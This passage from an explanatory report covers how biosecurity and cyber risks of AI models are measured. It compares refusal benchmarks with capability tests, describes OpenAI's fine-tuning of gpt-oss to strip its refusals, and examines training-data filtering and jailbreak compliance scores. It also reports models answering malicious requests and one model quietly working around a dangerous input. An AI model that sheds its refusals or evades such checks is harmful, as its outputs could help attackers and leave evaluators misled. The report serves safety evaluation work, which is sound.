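Some responses also fall between refusal and full compliance. The early version of GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes swapped the dangerous input for a harmless one and kept helping. That reduces the immediate danger, but SecureBio warns that the user might be able to apply the same help to a dangerous input. Counting these responses as either refusals or full compliance would be misleading.

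SecureBio's approach would work well on a filtered model. If a filter had removed the relevant virology from the training data, even the railfree version should score badly on the knowledge tests, however often the other versions refused. For an open-weight model, SecureBio would also have to measure how fine-tuning the model or giving it the missing text changes its scores.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

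OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it was preparing to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) includes the usual safety scores. On a standard set of forbidden requests, gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers 96.7% to 100% of the time, depending on the category. With known jailbreaks, the range was 97.9% to 99.3%. On a harder set of longer, more realistic conversations, it was 69.2% to 96.7%.

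In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a companion study from OpenAI, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that such scores describe only the version the developer releases, which an attacker can change. The researchers therefore acted as attackers, training one version of gpt-oss to stop refusing and others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They assumed a skilled attacker who had millions of dollars to spend on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI kept the altered models private.

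The first kind of training reduced refusals to almost nothing and left the model's general abilities intact. Its effect on one biology test shows how easily a refusal can be mistaken for inability. The test requires long written answers about biological threats, which a judge model marks against detailed rubrics. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. The version trained for biology scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%.

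Other low scores did reflect inability. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. In cybersecurity, the released version had never refused the test tasks, and further training made little difference. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning promising approaches too soon.

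Wallace and colleagues concluded that the altered models were less capable overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below its "High" risk threshold. On most biology tests, another open-weight model scored about as well as gpt-oss, though gpt-oss was slightly ahead on some. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The comparison probably understates what the other open models could do, because OpenAI did not fine-tune them in the same way. Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging a release only by what it adds to existing models, because a series of releases that each add very little could still reach a dangerous level of capability.

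OpenAI asked two organisations, METR and SecureBio, and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent.

### Did filtering make gpt-oss safer?

The model card describes very briefly how OpenAI filtered out hazardous biosecurity text. OpenAI reused filters it had built for GPT-4o, and the card does not state how much text they removed. Wallace and colleagues add that OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half.

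Wallace and colleagues tested whether leaving dangerous biology material out of gpt-oss's training data had worked. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, did the same to o4-mini, and compared the two. o4-mini is a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been filtered in the same way. If the filtering had removed much knowledge, gpt-oss should have done worse at biology than its general ability would predict. It did not, so they conclude that the filtering had no substantial effect.

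This is weak evidence about filtering in general. The two models differ in other ways that could have hidden an effect. Halving a collection of biology papers is also much milder than removing a subject, since a model can learn the same fact from the papers that remain. Casper and colleagues compare the result with EleutherAI's success and suggest that the effect of filtering may depend on how the developer does it. They add that model cards often lack the information needed for a precise comparison, such as how much data the developer filtered out and how much computing it used to do so.

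Wallace and colleagues' approach also has a gap that would matter more for a thoroughly filtered model. They mainly used a form of training that rewards a model for good answers, which is better at bringing out and sharpening existing abilities than at teaching many new facts. They acknowledge that putting the filtered documents back might have improved the model further. EleutherAI tried a similar attack when it fine-tuned its filtered models on biology papers. A worst-case test of a filtered model needs to include this kind of attack, or evaluators may wrongly conclude that an attacker cannot obtain knowledge that is easily restored.

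### Government compliance scores

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests American and Chinese models. In September 2025 it published a comparison that included three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the most secure of the three responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for American reference models.

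That gap is informative when the models know how to do what the user asks. But a filtered model with no refusal training might also respond to 94% of the requests, and it would then rank alongside DeepSeek's model even if its answers on the filtered subjects were useless.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) does better at separating capability from refusals. CAISI considers GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to have probably been the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. CAISI switched off American closed models' outer safeguards, such as classifiers, to measure capability, and switched them back on to measure refusals. It tested GLM-5.2 without any added safeguards, as someone running the model on their own computers would probably use it.

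CAISI used one cybersecurity benchmark, ExploitBench, to measure both models' ability and their willingness to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.2 did roughly half as well as the two American models, reaching 21.4% of the possible milestones compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40.7% for GPT-5.5. On the ten tasks where CAISI recorded refusals, GLM-5.2 never refused.

For biology, CAISI published results only on models' willingness to answer. GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive questions than the American models did and fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI says its test "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy". A judge decides whether each response fully complies, and a separate score measures the percentage of relevant keywords it contains.

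The keyword score might detect a filtered model that lacks a subject's vocabulary, but it would be less likely to detect one that uses the right words and gets the facts wrong. The false instructions for tempering chocolate mention melting, stirring, cooling and rewarming, so they could match most of a keyword list while giving a temperature that ruins the chocolate.

CAISI's general science tests would not show whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge, because a good filter removes little other science. A filtered model could do well on those tests and also comply with most of the sensitive biology questions, so it would look both capable and permissive. CAISI would need to add a biology test with known answers to show that the model had little dangerous knowledge.

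A model that refuses can seem safer than it is. CAISI kept every model's refusal training in place, even in the capability tests. It describes its safeguard results as a lower bound because they measure only how easily someone can misuse a model through prompts, without removing its refusal training.

Refusal rates also depend on what the evaluator asks, so a single rate can hide how a model's behavior varies between tasks. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious purpose, even under public jailbreaks, but it refused none of the exploit-development tasks, which were not framed as overtly malicious. It also refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber and dual-use-biology tasks, according to The Next Web.

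### What developers disclose about filtering

Evaluators could design better tests if they knew what a developer had removed. EleutherAI found in 2025 that such details were missing, and documentation of open-weight models was still thin a year later. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the official documents for 41 model releases against 24 yes-or-no criteria about pretraining. They searched for releases up to late August 2026.

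The 27 open-weight releases met an average of only 5.19 criteria, and none met more than ten. For fourteen releases, the developer explained why it had processed the data; for ten, it described the methods; and for six, it gave enough detail about the techniques. These criteria cover all kinds of data processing, so a developer could probably satisfy them by explaining how it removed duplicate pages, without mentioning dangerous subjects. A developer that didn't describe any filtering may still have filtered its data.

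Newer releases were not reliably better documented. Islam and Zaman compared successive releases in ten model families and found that the documentation score fell in 11 cases, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over its series. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a filter described for one model was also used for the next, unless the developer says so.

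The other 14 releases in the audit included much more of their training code and data, and all of them met every criterion on data processing. Outsiders can directly inspect the text such models were trained on.

Developers of commercial models may have good reasons not to publish their data, but they could still describe their filters usefully. EleutherAI published the share of documents it removed, the length of its term list and how often the list flagged harmless text. None of those figures reveals where to find dangerous documents. Large developers can also report the effect of filtering, as Moonshot AI did when it published its model's hacking scores with and without the measures it took to limit that skill.

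### What researchers ask of evaluators

Casper and colleagues call for testers to tamper with an open-weight model before measuring its risks. They also argue that openness about methods and evaluations, as well as weights, will be key to making the field rigorous.

More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from AI companies and government safety institutes, set similar priorities after a conference in Singapore in May 2026. They want developers of open-weight models to test for worst-case misuse before release, including deliberate retraining for harm. If a developer claims to have removed dangerous knowledge, they want tests to confirm that nobody can easily train it back in. For biological and chemical weapons, they also ask for studies of how much a model adds to a would-be attacker's abilities, with practical thresholds for what increase is unacceptable.

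Careful filtering has been described as the safeguard currently hardest to remove from a released model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also rates filtering among the most durable defences, but recommends combining it with other defences because a filtered model can still use dangerous information in text it is given.

Few assessors could do all of this for every model. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own training system and assumed an attacker with a budget of millions of dollars. A laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues takes so long that developers may release several newer models before it ends.

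### The case for keeping refusal tests

Refusal tests are quick and cheap enough to run on almost any model that can hold a conversation. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 542 biology prompts, each written by an expert with a doctorate. A model should refuse 398 of them when the general public asks and answer the other 144. The researchers state that the benchmark measures whether a model responds, not what knowledge it contains. They argue that studies of how much models help people in the real world are too expensive, slow and ethically constrained to replace tests like theirs.

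SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* gives results for 52 models from ten developers. Refusal rates on the dangerous prompts ranged from under 10% to almost 100%, and the best open-weight model refused less than half. Almost every model answered nearly all the harmless prompts, so most of the cautious models were not refusing everything related to biology.

Because the test is cheap, SecureBio can repeat it. Over three months, it found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts had risen by almost 30% after Google added a safeguard outside the model, while the model answered as many harmless prompts as before. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 began refusing less. A slow, expensive study would probably miss changes like these. SecureBio also found the weakness in the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra within days, and OpenAI changed the model before release,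 which is an even better argument for refusal tests.

Refusal tests also cover harms that need no special knowledge. The gpt-oss model card has scores for harassment, hate, sexual content and encouragement of self-harm. Any fluent model can write a threatening message, so the main question is whether it will. Filtering has worked poorly against such harms, so developers rely heavily on refusal training to prevent them.

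These tests are most useful for closed models, but they also show what happens when an ordinary user makes a harmful request to an open-weight model. SecureBio itself points out that strong safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if people can freely download a capable model that answers anything.

A filtered model could score badly on BioTIER even if it lacks dangerous knowledge. BioTIER's 249 most dangerous prompts concern knowledge that Marshall and colleagues think developers should both leave out of the training data and train models to refuse to discuss with general users. A developer who followed only the filtering advice might produce a model that tries to answer all 249 prompts, gets them wrong and receives one of the worst scores. SecureBio found that many of the models with low refusal rates were older or smaller, and some of those may also know too little to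 help much. SecureBio plans to start scoring the quality of responses, which could distinguish these models from the dangerous ones if the scoring checks whether the answers are correct.
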